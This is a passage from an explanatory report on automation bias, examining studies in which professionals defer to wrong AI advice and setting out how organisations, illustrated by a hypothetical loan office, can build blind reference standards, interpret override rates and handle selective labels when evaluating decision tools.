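| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, got fewer than half of their ratings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

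Later experiments produced much smaller numbers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted readings, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong estimate when shown a wrong AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11% for the same kind of error.

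Some of those 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart and without advice, will sometimes give figures on opposite sides of 25%. But the count also leaves out shifts that didn't cross that threshold. In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 against 0.55). Similarly, a loan tool that estimates household income could change an officer's income estimate on many files but the decision on only a few.

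The lowest rate comes from the military study. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a few seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them a recommendation, and let them change their answer. On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, although they can't prove it. The cadets also did much better in the practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), but practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

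The best evidence on the effect of wrong advice from language models is a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025). All 44 physicians, recruited in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. It put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

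### Why the measured effects differ so much

Much of the spread comes from what each study divides by. The loan office with the weaker tool shows how far this can go. Its officers make 81 new errors by giving way, and every figure below describes those same 81 errors:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all files | 81 / 1,000 | 8.1% |
| Share of files on which the tool was wrong | 81 / 150 | 54% |
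| Share of files on which the tool was wrong and the officer would have been right | 81 / 135 | 60% |
| Accuracy when the tool was right, minus accuracy when it was wrong | 96% − 36% | 60 points |

Rosbach and colleagues used the measure in the top row of the table, and Dratsch and colleagues used the one in the bottom row. So an office whose staff defer to the tool in 60% of disagreements could report about 8% with the first measure, close to the pathologists' result, or a gap of 60 points with the second, the same as for the inexperienced radiologists. The West Point results also change with the denominator. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates roughly doubled, to 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

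Rates calculated over all cases also depend on how often the tool is wrong. If a tool errs on only 2% of files and officers accept all its recommendations without checking, the new errors can't exceed 2% of files. Sánchez notes that 12 of the 40 suggestions in the mammography experiment were wrong, a far higher share than in systems in clinical use. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether radiologists follow wrong advice, but it gives a poor estimate of how many patients this would affect.

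According to Diagnostic Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without the AI. Part of the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% may therefore reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. There is separate evidence that wrong suggestions do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions and incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline.

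The gap reported in the physicians' trial is an average over six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the whole effect came from those three, the gap on them was about twice as large, or 23 points on the reasoning score. It may have been larger still among participants who read ChatGPT's advice, since only about 70% consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The tasks also differed in two ways that would probably produce more deference in the mammography experiment. The cadets and the public committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion when they were still deciding. On the easier rounds, the cadets and the public could also compare the aircraft with a guide, whereas a BI-RADS category is hard to verify on the spot. Nobody has tested how much of the gap these differences explain.

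There is less evidence from actual practice, but it is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about errors, because doctors could write ordinary-looking notes and still miss something that the chatbot had missed.

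Advice from people can cause the same problem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. An office that replaced its tool with a senior colleague's written recommendations would still have to ask whether its officers were checking them.

### What makes people check less

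People check less when checking takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized experiment in which 2,784 online workers reviewed greenhouse-gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct value. The workers who had to enter corrections rejected fewer figures and let more errors through.

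Their overall accuracy, however, was slightly higher in the raw results (68% against 66%) and no different in the statistical models, because the extra work also discouraged people from changing figures that were already right. Whether such a requirement helps or harms depends on how common and how serious each kind of mistake is. If a loan office makes officers justify every departure from the tool, they could make fewer careless departures but also fewer necessary ones.

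The type of error made a bigger difference. The workers caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counted. The loan office should expect the same pattern. An officer can see at a glance that the tool has miscopied an income figure, but to notice that it has counted a payment the rules exclude, the officer must know the rules and have a reason to apply them.

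It is less clear whether bonuses make people check more carefully. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports an experiment with 114 participants in which a larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10% of workers and found no effect, perhaps because the bonus was small (£0.75) or the workers were already trying their best.

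The 2022 experiment also found less overreliance on a hard task when the system highlighted the basis for its answer. Liu and colleagues conclude from more recent work that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. These findings may be compatible if explanations help when they make checking easier. If the loan tool highlights the words "paid every two weeks" on the payslip, the officer can check its reading in seconds. A fluent paragraph on why the applicant earns too much would give the officer more to read without helping them find the mistake any faster.

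To test the effect of time pressure, the pathology experiment had the experts work through half of the images with a ten-second countdown. They changed a right estimate to a wrong one equally often with and without it, in 19 out of 280 cases each time, though with so few changes the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency. After these changes, the estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points on average with the countdown and by 19.4 without it. The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure.

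Inexperience makes commission errors more likely, as the mammography results show. The pathologists with more years in the field also relied less on the AI. The physicians who took the 20-hour general course in AI still followed wrong advice, but, as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. Attitudes may matter too. Among the online workers who had answered a survey on AI at least a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors, and the sceptics were more accurate overall.

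A tool's good record can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Beck and colleagues, however, made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong and found no difference in how people handled the next seven. Three examples may be too few to build or destroy trust, so this result is weak evidence of how an officer would treat a tool after seeing it be right for six months.

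People may defer more to a tool simply because they have been told it is good. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when Kahn and colleagues described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still undergoing testing. For the public, the description made almost no difference. If the loan office tells its officers that the tool agreed with them on 90% of past files, they could defer to it more, which would raise the agreement rate again.

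More specific information can have the opposite effect. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the physicians who saw only the recommendations. The size of automation bias therefore depends partly on the screen officers look at, so an office that redesigns the screen can't assume its earlier measurements still apply.

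### When assisted decisions become the record

Every decision that an officer makes with the tool goes into the archive. If someone later uses that archive to validate the tool again, choose its replacement or train a new model, the reference standard will include decisions that the tool influenced.

The weaker loan tool agrees with 78% of the decisions that officers made alone, but with 91.2% of a year of assisted decisions, although the tool has not improved. A supplier then offers a much better tool, which is right on 95% of files and makes errors that are independent of everyone else's.

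| Agreement with | Old tool (85% accurate) | New tool (95% accurate) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions officers made alone | 78% | 86% |
| Decisions officers made with the old tool | 91.2% | 83.3% |

The new tool scores eight points higher than the old one on the older files but about eight points lower on the recent ones, because its output differs from the errors that the old tool introduced into them. An office that prefers recent data, which is normally sensible, would keep the worse tool.

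The errors in the record also become more systematic. When the officers worked alone, they made 100 errors in 1,000 files, only 15 of which the tool would also have made. With the tool, they make 130 errors, 96 of which the tool also makes. A model trained on these decisions can learn a consistent pattern of mistakes, whereas the earlier mistakes were mostly scattered. Beck and colleagues describe this cycle in data labelling, where people correct an AI system's suggested labels and the results train the next system. They cite earlier research showing that errors in such data are more systematic than errors in labels that people produce alone.

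A second reviewer doesn't solve the problem if they have also seen the recommendation. Two loan officers who work alone, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, agree on 82% of files. If both see the weaker tool's recommendation and adopt it in 60% of the cases where they disagree with it, they agree with each other on 86.6% of files, even though each has become less accurate. Beck and colleagues warn that studies reporting good quality from AI-suggested labels often rely on this kind of agreement, which can overstate quality when all the reviewers saw the same suggestions.

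The damage is easiest to limit when the tool is introduced. If each file records whether the officer saw a recommendation before deciding, an evaluator can at least separate assisted decisions from unassisted ones. But if every officer uses the tool on every file, there are no unassisted decisions after launch, so some offices continue to have staff decide a sample of cases without it.

### Why a low override rate proves little

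Organisations often cite the override rate, the share of cases in which the person decides against the recommendation, as evidence that human oversight works or that the tool is good. When the tool makes a definite recommendation on every file, the override rate is 100% minus the agreement rate in use, so it has the same weaknesses. The override rate is 8.8% for the loan office's weaker tool and 4% for its better one. Either figure could come from an excellent tool whose officers check everything or a mediocre tool whose officers check very little.

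The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people rejected fewer suggestions because rejecting one required more typing. If the loan office adds a mandatory text box for overrides, its override rate will probably fall, and it would be wrong to report that fall as growing confidence in the tool.

A high override rate doesn't rule out harm from automation bias either. The pathologists were generally reluctant to abandon their own judgement, and moved their estimates across the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 readings. Of those 67 changes, 38 were for the worse. But their estimates became more accurate on average, because the AI improved many of them without moving them across the threshold. Counting how often the pathologists sided with the AI would not have shown either effect.

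The loan office needs to know how many of the tool's errors its officers catch. With the weaker tool, officers were right in 54 of their 88 overrides, so they caught 54 of the tool's 150 errors, or 36%. With the better tool, they caught 18 of 90 errors, or 20%, and most of their 40 overrides were mistakes. The office can't calculate either percentage from the override log alone, because the log doesn't show who was right.

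Sánchez proposes monitoring override and disagreement rates as a safety indicator, but adds that nobody has yet validated them for that purpose. These rates are most useful as a prompt to investigate. If the override rate falls from 10% to 3% over six months while the tool and the caseload stay the same, the officers' behaviour has probably changed. The office should then find out whether they have learned when to trust the tool or have stopped reading the files, which requires establishing the right answer on a sample of cases without relying on anyone who has seen the tool's recommendation.

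## Building a reference standard that does not copy the record

To learn how often a tool is right, an organisation needs answers that come from neither its archive nor the tool. It can get them by having reviewers decide a sample of past cases without seeing the original decisions or the tool's output, but these answers are only useful if the organisation has first settled what makes a decision correct.

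### Deciding what "correct" means

Some decisions are correct if they apply a rule properly to the facts. The loan office's income limit works this way, since a household is either under the limit or over it. Whether a bail decision is correct depends more on the outcome, because the judge wants to release people who will return to court and commit no crimes in the meantime. When a university chooses between two good applicants, the most anyone can ask for is a judgement that a competent colleague would defend.

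A single decision can involve several of these standards. Under the loan office's rule on recent urgent expenses, the date on the bill is a fact, but whether a broken washing machine counts as an urgent expense is a matter of judgement. An evaluator should therefore define correctness separately for each requirement.

In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) apply the social-science concept of validity to this problem. A measure is valid if it closely reflects what it is meant to measure. They suggest that staff first think of the question they would ask an oracle who knew the future, then compare it with what their data records. Staff at a child-abuse hotline might ask whether a child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. Their data may show only whether someone called about the child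 again, which can happen without any harm and may not happen when there is harm.

The same gap exists in bail. Nobody can observe all crime, so developers often train models on re-arrests instead. But police arrest some racial groups more often than others even for crimes those groups commit at about the same rate, so a model that predicts re-arrests well can still predict crime badly.

The loan office's oracle question is whether an officer with unlimited time and every document would find that the applicant currently meets all the conditions. The archive shows only what one officer concluded in about 20 minutes.

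Coston and colleagues treat a model's ability to reproduce human decisions as a form of reliability, meaning consistency between two methods. A reliable measure can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high, although a very unreliable one can't be valid. They also cite a warning that comparing a measure with an accepted benchmark proves little if the benchmark has the same flaws, which applies to new reference standards as much as to old records.

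### Writing the checklist and choosing the cases

If reviewers only answer "approve" or "refuse", nobody can see where they went wrong or why they disagreed. A checklist breaks the decision into questions that a reviewer can answer from the file. For the loan office it might include:

- What pay period does each payslip cover, and what is the household's monthly income?
- Does a document show an expense from the past 30 days?
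- Is that expense urgent under the office's written guidance?
- Does the ledger show an unpaid earlier loan?

The first question would probably have prevented the mistake with the two-weekly payslip. Reviewers mark each requirement "satisfied", "not satisfied" or "unclear", and the applicant qualifies only if all are satisfied.

The sample should include both approvals and refusals. For quality checks of SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, eCFR's *§ 275.10 Scope and purpose* requires states to sample households that receive benefits as well as households whose benefits they denied, suspended or ended. If refusals are rare, the office can review a larger share of them and give each one less weight when it calculates overall results.

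The sample also needs difficult cases. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that leaving them out makes a test look better than it will be in use. The files should also resemble the ones the tool will handle. If the loan office raised its income limit last year, reviewers should apply the new limit to every file, even if the officer correctly applied the old one.

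### Deciding blind and settling disputes

Automation bias affects reviewers as well as officers. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), agreement between experts' annotations and a language model's, measured with Cohen's kappa, averaged 43.9% when the experts worked alone and 71.5% when they saw the model's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with 410 online workers on subjective tasks. When the researchers scored the model against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, its F1 score (which combines the share of relevant items a model finds with the share of its finds that are right) rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

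The recorded decision and the outcome can influence reviewers in the same way. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026), on medical prediction models, recommends that reviewers see only records available at the time, and that evaluators mix patients who later had the outcome with patients who did not. To follow this advice, the loan office would have to remove the decision letter, the officer's notes and any repayment history from each file.

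Hiding the original decisions from reviewers does not remove a bias they share with the people who made those decisions. If St George's had asked its own assessors to grade old applications this way, they would probably have marked down women and people with non-European names again. The school could have hidden names, birthplaces and sex, and brought in assessors from elsewhere.

Having several reviewers per case reduces individual mistakes. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

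0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Majority voting improves accuracy less when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If a misleading document lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40%, the majority of three reviewers is right only 35% of the time, so voting is less accurate than using a single reviewer.

When the first two reviewers agree on a yes-or-no question, a third can't change the majority, so the office needs a third decision only on files where they disagree. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of files, so a sample of 600 files needs about 1,308 decisions instead of 1,800. At 20 minutes each, that is 436 hours instead of 600.

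According to the FDA, the decision to make a further check can reasonably depend on the results of earlier checks, but not on the result of the test under evaluation. The loan office can therefore call in the third reviewer when the two blind reviewers disagree with each other, but not because they disagree with the tool.

Some evaluators settle disputes by showing reviewers the other side's reasoning. In *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a blinded clinician judged whether patients qualified for clinical trials and disagreed with the reference answer in 15 of 32 cases. The researchers then showed the clinician the reference answer with arguments for it, and asked the clinician to revise the original answer, keep it or mark the case as ambiguous, giving a one-line reason. The clinician kept the original answer only once. This may mean the reference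 answers were usually defensible, or that the clinician gave way to one-sided arguments. The researchers say this step was not a blinded review.

The risk is greater when the other side is the tool. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded the importance of facts from medical consultations and disagreed with a machine's grade on 15 of them. After seeing the machine's grade and reasoning, the clinician changed five grades to "critical" and kept the other ten. According to the paper, the quick blind review had missed some context. That is plausible, but the researchers reopened only the disagreements, so the second review did not recover any context that both the clinician and the machine had missed.

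It is safer to let reviewers discuss each other's reasons without seeing the tool's output, and to keep their original answers on file. The office should finish the reference standard before anyone compares it with the tool's output. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) advises evaluators to report only agreement, not diagnostic accuracy, unless experts set the reference answers in advance and independently of the system being tested.

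### The Los Angeles court study

The study of default judgments mentioned earlier followed most of this procedure on real cases. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so usually nobody but the court looks for mistakes in the plaintiff's claim. Court attorneys check up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, although they have more than a dozen legal requirements to verify.

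Worledge and colleagues built an AI tool to help with these checks. They chose not to use the court's decisions as the correct answers because limited time and resources may have distorted them, and because they did not want the tool to amplify past biases. Their findings support that choice. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on the requirements they studied, but the researchers found six with defects serious enough to bar judgment. If the measure were agreement with the court, a program that caught exactly those six would have scored 93.5%, lower than the 100% for a program that approved everything.

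To create new labels, a practising lawyer and a law professor worked with judges and court attorneys on guidelines for seven requirements. The requirements included a valid sworn declaration, proof of who owned the debt, and a lawsuit filed within four years of the last payment. Trained law students spent about 14 minutes per case answering the questions under each requirement. Three students labelled each case independently, and the majority answer became the reference standard.

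On five requirements, the students agreed with each other 88% to 97% of the time, with kappas from 0.50 to 0.77. On the other two, they found every case valid, so the study gives no kappa. The lowest kappa, 0.50, was for the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, although the students agreed on 92% of those labels. The labels for that requirement are therefore less reliable than the 92% suggests, and a majority vote among students may not always match what an experienced attorney would decide.

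The students marked only 11 of 8,400 answers "unclear", but they disagreed 12% of the time about the date of last payment and the filing deadline. Reviewers evidently don't flag every close call, so an evaluator should also look for close calls among the disagreements.

The study exists in two versions with different totals. For the first version, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, the researchers labelled 200 cases and audited 100 in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 37 had errors that needed amendment, and that the court should have reduced the sum in four and refused judgment in four. For the July 2026 revision, they dropped a few cases, mostly because they lacked three independent labels, and audited all 188 that remained. The corresponding figures were 32%, 10% and 4%.

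Worledge and colleagues don't say whether a case can appear in more than one of these groups, so the share of judgments with at least one such error could be anywhere from 32% to 46% in the revision, and from 37% to 45% in the first version. All these figures could be too low, because the researchers did not count "unclear" answers as court errors. When they tested the tool, they counted "unclear" as "not satisfied", since a person should look at those cases.

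They used 20 cases to develop the tool and kept 168 for testing. The tool ran on the language model GPT-4.1. It searched the filings for relevant passages, checked that its quotations appeared in them, and gave a recommendation with citations. On its own, it was 87% to 98% accurate, depending on the requirement.

To test for bias, the researchers ran 155 cases eight times each, with defendants' names that suggested different combinations of race and gender. Average accuracy never differed by more than 0.76 percentage points between groups. This is good evidence against a large overall effect of names, although changes in opposite directions on different cases could cancel out in the average. The test did not vary addresses or spending patterns, which can also indicate race or income.

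The researchers then ran a randomized trial in which 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each after 80 minutes of training. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement (a relative gain of 6.0%) and took 25.9% less time. Both groups used the same checklist, so the checklist does not explain the difference. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages. On the balance at write-off, for example, accuracy was 95% with the tool and 86% without it.

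The evidence on the most serious errors is much more limited. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have barred judgment, so the rejection rates of 73% and 82% amount to eight and nine correct rejections. The result for claims that asked for too much money is stronger. Students with the tool caught 17 of 18, and students without it caught 11 of 18.

Students with the tool caught most of its mistakes, but they also followed some that unassisted students avoided. Court staff might do better because they have more experience, or worse because they have four minutes per case rather than ten and would use the tool for months. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court. Even the unassisted students rejected more defective claims than the court had, possibly because of the checklist and extra time, so the study will need a group that uses the checklist without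 the tool.

### Cases with no clear answer

A reference standard needs an "indeterminate" class for cases that competent reviewers can't settle. Guerdan and colleagues showed that forcing a single answer on such cases can lead to choosing the wrong tool. How evaluators handle these cases can also change a study's conclusion.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI system and once without it, four weeks apart. The AI was trained on labels from a public repository, and the researchers chose the images so that its answers matched those labels on 70% of them. They first scored the students against the repository's labels. They then asked a radiologist and two trainee radiologists to grade the images without seeing the labels, the AI's output or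 the students' answers. The panel found 23 of the 50 images indeterminate.

| Reference standard | Images | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository labels | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% | 0.002 |
| New panel | 27 | 78.4% | 80.8% | 0.178 |

The AI clearly helped when judged by the repository's labels, but the gain was half as large and no longer significant when judged by the panel's. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI made no difference, is below 0.05.

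High scores were also easier to get on the 27 remaining images because the panel found arthritis in 21 of them. A student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.

Most of the change came from leaving out the 23 indeterminate images. On the 27 clear ones, the students' gain was also not significant when measured against the repository's own labels (p = 0.087). The AI had mainly helped students match the repository on images where the panel saw no clear answer. When Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the indeterminate ones as all healthy or all arthritic, the gain was not significant either way.

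The AI may still have helped. A real gain is harder to detect with fewer images, and two other tests on the same 27 images found a small but statistically significant improvement. The study shows more clearly that a measured benefit can depend on the reference standard. Measured over-reliance also changed with the standard. Students ended up agreeing with a wrong AI answer in 15.6% of decisions when judged by the repository's labels and in 7.8% when judged by the panel's.

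The study also does not show that the panel was right and the repository wrong. Before discussion, the panel's agreement on the five-grade scale was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.181. The kappa was 0.381 on the simpler question of whether arthritis was present. Only one member was a fully qualified radiologist. The panel settled disputes by discussion without a fixed rule, so two images with identical initial grades could end up with different final ones. It also graded more severely on average than the repository, so some apparent corrections may only reflect its strictness. These kappas are well below those of the court study, and an organisation that gets kappas this low should rewrite its guidelines or find better reviewers before using the labels to judge a tool.

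The most transparent way to handle indeterminate cases is to report results under several assumptions. The FDA suggests this for ambiguous test results, counting them as positive in one set of figures and negative in another. The same method works for ambiguous reference answers. Suppose the loan office reviews 300 files and 30 are indeterminate. The tool is right on 255 of the other 270, and it recommends 20 approvals and 10 refusals for the indeterminate files.

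| Treatment of the 30 indeterminate files | Tool's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Left out | 94.4% |
| All counted as approvals | 91.7% |
| All counted as refusals | 88.3% |

The full range is wider than these figures show. The tool's accuracy would be 85% if it were wrong on all 30 files and 95% if it were right on all of them. If the office requires 90%, it can't tell from this sample whether the tool passes. The office could clarify its rules and review the 30 files again, or have officers decide such cases without a recommendation.

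### Why agreed cases need checking too

Reviewing only the cases in which the tool and the record disagree takes less work, but it misses every error that they share. Suppose the loan office extends its test to 10,000 files, and the tool agrees with the record on 9,000 of them. Blind reviewers then decide a random sample of 300 files from the 9,000 and another 300 from the 1,000 on which the tool and the record disagree.

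| | Tool and record agree | Tool and record disagree |
|---|---|---|
| All files | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Files reviewed | 300 | 300 |
| Tool wrong in the reviewed files | 15 (5%) | 135 (45%) |
| Estimated tool errors in all files | 450 | 450 |

The tool made an estimated 900 errors in 10,000 files, or 9%. If the office had reviewed only the disagreements, it would have found 450 errors and reported 4.5%. The unweighted rate in the sample, 150 errors in 600 reviewed files, is 25%. This is too high because disagreements make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the archive. The office therefore has to calculate separate error rates for agreements and disagreements, and apply each rate to the number of those files in the archive.

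The same reviews give the officers' error rate. With only two possible answers, the officers were wrong on the 5% of agreed files where the tool was wrong (450 files) and the 55% of disagreed files where the tool was right (550 files). They therefore made 1,000 errors, or 10% of all files, so the tool did about as well as the officers.

The FDA advises against rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree, which it calls "discrepant resolution." In its worked example, a new medical test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about seven of those 211. If an evaluator rechecks only the nine disagreements and corrects the older test's results, apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right about only 96.4% of patients. Rechecking in this way can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so apparent agreement would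 rise even if the evaluator settled each disagreement by flipping a coin.

Something similar happened in SNAP, where states review a sample of cases to measure how often they pay the wrong amount. Auditors from the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General (USDA OIG) found that in all eight states they visited, consultants or committees re-examined the errors reviewers had found and worked to reduce them instead of reporting them. This tended to make the error rate look too low. *SNAP QC Update* counts it as bias to scrutinize error cases more than other cases. USDA's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports that the department found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies and could not calculate a national error rate for 2015. The OIG auditors suggested having the federal agency or a third party review the cases instead of relying on the states' figures.

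### How many cases to review

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show how to calculate the uncertainty when an evaluator reviews samples of both agreed and disagreed cases. For the loan office, a slightly simplified version is

standard error = √(0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 300 + 0.1² × 0.45 × 0.55 / 300) = 0.012

The tool agreed with the past human decision on 90% of files, and was wrong on an estimated 5% of those. It disagreed on the other 10%, and was wrong on an estimated 45% of those, which gives an overall error rate of 9%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of that estimate, so the tool's true error rate is probably between 6.7% and 11.3%.

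Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the agreed files, because each one reviewed stands for 30 files in the archive. Reviewing 480 agreed and 120 disagreed files would narrow the margin from 2.3 to 2.0 percentage points with no extra work. A simple random sample of 600 would be as precise as the equal split, but would include only about 60 disagreements, which may be too few to learn why the tool and the officers differ. In a medical example by Hawkins and colleagues, sampling each combination of results separately reduced the number of expensive tests needed for the same precision from about 1,450 to 800.

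The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If the reviewers share a misunderstanding of the income rule, reviewing more files will narrow the margin without correcting the mistake.

When reviewers find no errors at all, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is obviously too optimistic. The rule of three gives a better answer: if there are no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*. It follows from asking how high the error rate could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no errors:

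(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If the tool had been right on all 300 agreed files, its error rate on such files could still be close to 1%. That would mean up to 90 errors among the 9,000.

A small check cannot confirm a very low error rate, even if it finds no disagreements. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on AI code review, reports a second check of 40 items that produced none. The paper notes that the true disagreement rate could still be about 7%, so the check could not confirm an error rate of around 0.5%. The second checker was also an AI model, so the two could have agreed because they made the same mistakes.

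## Using outcomes when past decisions determined which ones were seen

Blind reviewers can tell the loan office whether a decision followed its rules, but not what happened afterwards. Repayment isn't one of the office's conditions for a loan, but the office lends from a limited fund, so before it adopts a tool it wants to know whether the tool's approvals would lead to more unpaid loans than its officers' do. The office can answer only part of that question from its archive, because applicants the officers refused never had a loan to repay.

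### Selective labels

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer for a case. Researchers call labels selective when past decisions determined which outcomes anyone observed. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained would have returned for trial, and a hospital never sees the result of a test that the doctor didn't order. The difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that the AI is supposed to improve.

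For a group of applicants whose files look alike, the chance of an unpaid loan has two parts:

P(unpaid) = P(unpaid | approved) × P(approved) + P(unpaid | refused) × P(refused)

The archive supplies every term except P(unpaid | refused), the probability that a loan would have gone unpaid given that the officer refused it. An evaluator who uses only the approved loans assumes that this term equals P(unpaid | approved), which is true only if officers' choices between similar files were unrelated to repayment.

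Officers often know things that the file omits. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files. The officers approve 60, and three of those (5%) don't repay. They refuse the other 40 because these applicants sounded unsure on the phone about how long their jobs would last. If the office had lent to those 40, 12 would not have repaid. The true rate for files like these is 15 in 100, three times the recorded rate. A tool that uses only the file can't distinguish the 60 from the 40, so it would approve all 100.

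The same thing happens at commercial lenders. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject applicants with a court judgment for debt, even though the lender's scoring model, which has no data on such judgments, would accept them. Applicants' own choices also leave gaps. Some turn down a loan because another bank has made them an offer, so the first bank never learns how they would have repaid (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*).

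One way to fill in the missing outcomes is to train a model on the approved cases and apply it to everyone. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, warn that models can perform poorly on types of case they have never seen. Another way is to assume that everyone in a group that officers always refused would have failed, which Mitchell and colleagues call convenient but unlikely to be true. Using experts' consistent decisions in place of missing outcomes relies on a similar trust in the experts. Statisticians can also give extra weight to similar cases with known outcomes, but there may be no such cases, as with the murder defendants in New Hampshire. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect this problem to be common, because the cases people find easiest to refuse never appear among the known outcomes.

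### What the record shows without any assumptions

Suppose the office has another 1,000 applications, and the officers approved 700 of them. Of those 700 loans, 70 (10%) went unpaid. The tool would also have approved 700 applicants, but a slightly different group.

| | Applicants | Unpaid loans |
|---|---|---|
| Officers and tool both approve | 600 | 42 |
| Officers approve, tool refuses | 100 | 28 |
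| Officers refuse, tool approves | 100 | Unknown |
| Officers and tool both refuse | 200 | Unknown |

If all 100 applicants whom only the tool approves had repaid, 42 of the tool's approved loans would be unpaid, or 6.0%. If none of them had repaid, 142 would be unpaid, or 20.3%. The officers' 10% is between these bounds, so the data can't show whether the tool or the officers would have had fewer unpaid loans.

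Scoring the tool only on its 600 approvals with known outcomes gives an unpaid rate of 7.0%, which appears better than the officers' rate. This comparison assumes that the 100 applicants whom the officers turned down would have repaid as reliably as the 600 whom both the tool and the officers approved.

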